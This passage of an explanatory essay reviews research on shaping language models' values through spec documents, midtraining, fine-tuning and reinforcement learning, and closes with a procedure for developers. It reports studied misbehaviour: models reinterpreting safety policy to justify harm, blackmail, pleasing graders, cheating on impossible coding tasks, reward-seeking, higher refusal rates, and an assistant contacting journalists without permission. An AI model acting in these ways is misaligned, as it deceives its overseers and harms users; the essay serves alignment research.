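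The team then kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens and varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000. The models trained on documents did better at every size, except that on Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning with reasoning matched them at the largest sizes, where both versions made almost no misaligned choices for the test to detect. On Qwen2.5-32B, the models trained on documents needed about 40 times less fine-tuning data to match the models trained without them. On Qwen3-32B, they needed about 60 times less when the examples had no reasoning and about 10 times less when the examples included it. Each curve comes from a single training run.

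Changing the prior reduces the amount of fine-tuning data needed, but the documents used to change it are training data too. If the average conversation ran to 500 tokens (an invented figure), 80,000 conversations would contain about as much text as the documents. A developer would still often prefer the documents, because a model can generate them from a spec without anyone deciding which situations to demonstrate.

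### More reasons or more rules

Li and colleagues also tested what a spec should contain, which bears on whether a developer should explain her rules or list more cases. They wrote three specs around the same five rules. The first stated the rules without explanation, the second explained the values behind each rule, and the third divided each rule into many subrules and was as long as the second. They used the same amount of training data for all three.

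Both longer specs led to fewer misaligned choices than the bare rules. The two longer specs differed most clearly in policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its own safety policy to justify something harmful.

| Spec used in training | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with more subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

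Several readings of a rule can fit all its examples, and a model engaged in motivated reasoning can choose the convenient one. Each subrule excludes only particular readings. Explaining the rule's purpose counts against any reading that defeats it, including readings the author never imagined, so explanations should work better here. But the result covers only one kind of bad reasoning in two related models, and subrules did help.

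The explanation also has to be explicit. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, a news report on the study, the documents had to present the behavior as a consequence of the value, and having the two appear together wasn't enough. A developer who adds reasons should therefore check that each one is tied to the action it is meant to explain.

### When changing the prior does little

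OpenAI's March 2026 experiment is the main evidence against relying on midtraining. Later training erased most of the difference between the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs and the one trained on text about badly behaved AIs.

One exception was a blackmail scenario, where the model trained on the good documents behaved better. Both models did at least as well on every chat test as a model trained on neither set. OpenAI's researchers suggest that documents about AI misconduct may simply make the subject more salient, whether the AIs in them behave well or badly, but they say they have no good explanation.

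Google DeepMind's results with Gemini fall in between. The team adapted Li and colleagues' method, midtraining the model on generated forum threads, emails and research papers about a world in which Gemini has the chosen traits, then fine-tuning it on chats that show the traits. The tests were deliberately unlike the training chats. In one, the model plays a therapist whose client has escalating delusions. Fine-tuning on chats improved the results on every safety test, slightly on some and substantially on others. Midtraining helped on most of them, often adding to the gains from the chats.

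| | Li and colleagues | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-32B | About the size of o4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Documents | Discussions of a spec and its reasons, 41 million tokens | Scenarios about fictional AIs, about 340 million tokens | Accounts of Gemini showing chosen traits |
| Training afterwards | Conversations that follow the spec | Mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training | Ordinary chats mixed with chats that show the traits |
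| Effect of the documents | Large | Mostly gone after later training | Positive on most safety tests |

OpenAI's documents did less than Li and colleagues' even though OpenAI used about eight times as much text, so the amount of text can't explain the difference. OpenAI's documents were fiction, but that is probably not the whole reason either, because stories about good AIs reduced misbehavior in *Teaching Claude Why*.

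The later training is a more likely explanation. Li and colleagues' conversations gave the model practice in acting on the values it had read about. OpenAI's math and coding tasks gave its model almost no such practice, and a long period of reinforcement learning could change the model's habits. Li and colleagues warn that their method might not hold up under heavy reasoning training. But the experiments also differ in their models, documents and tests, so this explanation remains a guess. One could test it by training copies of the same model on each combination of documents and later training.

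Google DeepMind's early failures also show how a model can learn about a trait without acquiring it. The first midtrained models could name the traits when asked what values an AI should have, but didn't reliably show them in conversation. The team spent many weeks without a positive result. Midtraining also often damaged the model's abilities, which made some tests hard to interpret, because a model that refuses to make a harmful tool call can look like one that can no longer use tools. Starting from a model that had only been through pretraining seemed to help, as did planning how each document would show the trait and why, but the team mostly didn't test these choices separately.

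### When the model writes its own examples

Reinforcement learning changes the problem because the developer chooses the tasks and the scoring procedure but doesn't supply the answers. The model's prior determines which answers it tries, and training can only strengthen those.

Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) works out the consequences in a very simple case. A model chooses among a few strategies, and each has a numerical score that determines how likely the model is to use it. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the current probability of strategy *i*, *r<sub>i</sub>* its reward and *r̄* the average reward, then the average training step changes the score by an amount proportional to

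$$p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

Two strategies with the same reward have the same value in the brackets, but the more likely one has a larger *p*, so it gets a larger increase and its lead grows with every step.

Suppose a model at first fails 90 percent of its coding tasks, succeeds on 6 percent by trying to help the user, and succeeds on 4 percent by trying to please the grader. Every success earns the same reward. Under the formula, by the time only 1 percent of attempts fail, the odds favor trying to help the user by about 12 to 1, up from 1.5 to 1.

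No example in this training distinguishes the two motives, so for an ideal Bayesian learner the odds would have stayed at 1.5 to 1 however long training went on. In reinforcement learning, examples that fit both motives equally well can still widen the gap, so the claim that a million of them would change nothing is false here. If pleasing the grader had started with the 6 percent, it would have ended up ahead by the same margin. Geodesic simulated runs of this kind and found that models with good and bad motives learned in exactly the same way during training, then behaved differently outside it.

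Chance also affects what a model learns, because real training estimates each step from a limited number of attempts. In the simulations, early luck could put either of two evenly matched strategies permanently ahead. Two training runs with the same prior, tasks and rewards can therefore teach different things.

A model that starts out behaving well can still learn to behave badly if bad behavior gets more reward. In another simulation, honest work solved 80 percent of the tasks and cheating obtained the reward every time. Models that rarely cheated at first learned to work honestly, but with enough further training they switched to cheating. The tasks that honest work couldn't solve were discriminating examples, and they favored cheating. Data can overrule a good prior as well as a bad one, because evidence accumulates in favor of whatever the scoring procedure actually rewards, even when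 that isn't what the developer wants.

These results all come from a model with three strategies and one task. Geodesic presents the model as an aid to intuition, not as proof that language models behave this way. It does cite an experiment by other researchers in which language models deliberately given mixed motives showed a similar pattern.

### What variety selects for

Højmark and colleagues describe a well-known agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of each level of a game, but learned to run to the right instead. Moving the coin around would have separated the rule "get the coin" from the rule "run right". More variety can therefore help, but it can also strengthen a rule that the developer doesn't want.

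*Physics of RL* describes a toy model of how this could happen. In each training environment, the model being trained either reasons about how to get reward or relies on skills specific to that environment. The toy model assumes that reasoning about reward helps at the start and carries over between environments, while the specific skills hardly carry over. Training in each new environment then strengthens reward-seeking in all the others. The less likely reward-seeking was at first, the more environments it needs to become dominant, but in the toy model enough variety can overcome even a very small initial probability. The essay describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, such as treating reward-seeking as a single quantity.

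Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, formalizes this line of thought in a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the paper tests it on reinforcement learning of language models. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

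It is still unclear whether this happens in ordinary training runs. Later versions of OpenAI's o3 sided more with the grader. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, ran the same test on published versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and didn't find the effect. Olmo probably had far less reinforcement learning than o3, so the two results may be compatible.

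The prediction matters for coverage because a cautious developer would add more kinds of task. Variety removes rules that work in only a few settings, but the prior and the rewards determine which of the rules that work everywhere the model learns. Caring about the user may work as widely as caring about the score, so the developer needs at least some tasks where the two lead to different answers and the scoring favors the right answer.

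### Rewarding good traits directly

In 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They replaced 5 percent of a standard reinforcement learning mix with conversations designed to test fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. In one conversation, a user wants to publish a medical claim based on a study the assistant cited earlier, but can't find the study. The assistant earns reward for clearly retracting the claim.

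They compared the new model with one that received the same amount of training on the standard mix alone. The new model did better on 44 of 53 other tests of safety and benefit to users, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and 3 of the declines were statistically significant.

The most informative run used only conversations about health. The resulting model improved on 17 of 19 tests, including tests of deception and of cheating on code. When programming tasks were impossible to solve honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The researchers write that they were initially surprised by how the improvement spread. The effect resembles emergent misalignment in reverse. However, the gain on the test based on Betley and colleagues' emergent misalignment questions was small and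 might be due to chance.

The health prompts didn't cover cheating on code, so the improvement depended on how the model generalized from its training. But the prompts alone didn't produce it. Rewarding the traits led to significant improvement on seven of ten representative tests, while another model trained on the same multi-domain conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness didn't improve significantly on any of them.

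Some of the improvement could come from refusing more often. The new model refused 23.9 percent of requests in the safety tests, up from 13.2 percent, and 2.7 percent of everyday requests, up from 1.5 percent. Among cases that neither model refused, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 tests. It might also have learned to recognize tests. It improved on 14 of 16 tests drawn from real user conversations, but by an average of only 3.6 points.

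In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the main experiment with openly available models. It worked on GPT-OSS-20B but had much weaker effects on the other models they tried. They think their generated data may not have been good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve. Either way, a developer can't assume that a training set that helped one model will help hers as much.

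### A procedure for deciding

The experiments suggest the following order of work for a developer whose model has misbehaved.

1. She writes down at least two rules that would explain both the model's good behavior in training and the failure. She then tests the model on new cases where those rules disagree, and sets some of these cases aside so that they never influence training.
2. If she can describe the failing cases and write the right answers, she adds cases. Each should separate the intended rule from a named rival, and some should show when the behavior is *not* wanted. She trains with increasing numbers of them and watches the cases she set aside.
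3. If the model improves on the added cases but not on different cases that call for the same principle, she adds reasons. She can put them in the answers or in documents that explain the behavior, and each must be tied to a particular action.
4. If failures keep appearing in unrelated situations, or the important cases are too dangerous to test, she changes the prior through midtraining. She follows it with demonstrations of the same values and compares the result with a model that received only the demonstrations.
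5. If reinforcement learning comes afterwards, she checks what the scoring rewards wherever the rival rules disagree, and corrects that before adding more tasks. She also includes tasks that reward the trait itself.
6. She repeats the tests after the last stage of training, since later stages can erase earlier gains.

Suppose the office assistant emails journalists without asking. The developer adds 200 examples about email, and the failure rate on new emails falls from 40 to 2 percent. If the assistant also starts asking before it posts to public channels, a few more cases may finish the job. If it still posts without asking 35 percent of the time, another 200 emails would be a waste, and she should explain why contact with outsiders needs permission. (These figures are invented.)

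Her choice also affects what other people can check.

| What she changes | What people can inspect | What they can learn only from tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Every input and answer, and which named rivals each one excludes | Whether the model follows a rival nobody named |
| Reasons | Whether each reason supports the action | Whether the model acts on the reason or only repeats it |
| The prior, by midtraining | The documents, mostly by sampling and searching | How they change the effect of later examples, and whether the change lasts |
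| Rewards | The tasks, the scoring rules and a sample of scored answers | Which motive produced the answers that earned the reward |

A few hundred discriminating cases are the easiest of these to review, since one person can read them in a day. Li and colleagues' 41 million tokens of documents would take a full-time reader about a year. In reinforcement learning, the answers that shaped the model may be lost unless the developer stores them. She should keep a sample from every part of the run, especially the beginning, when small differences between strategies can still grow.
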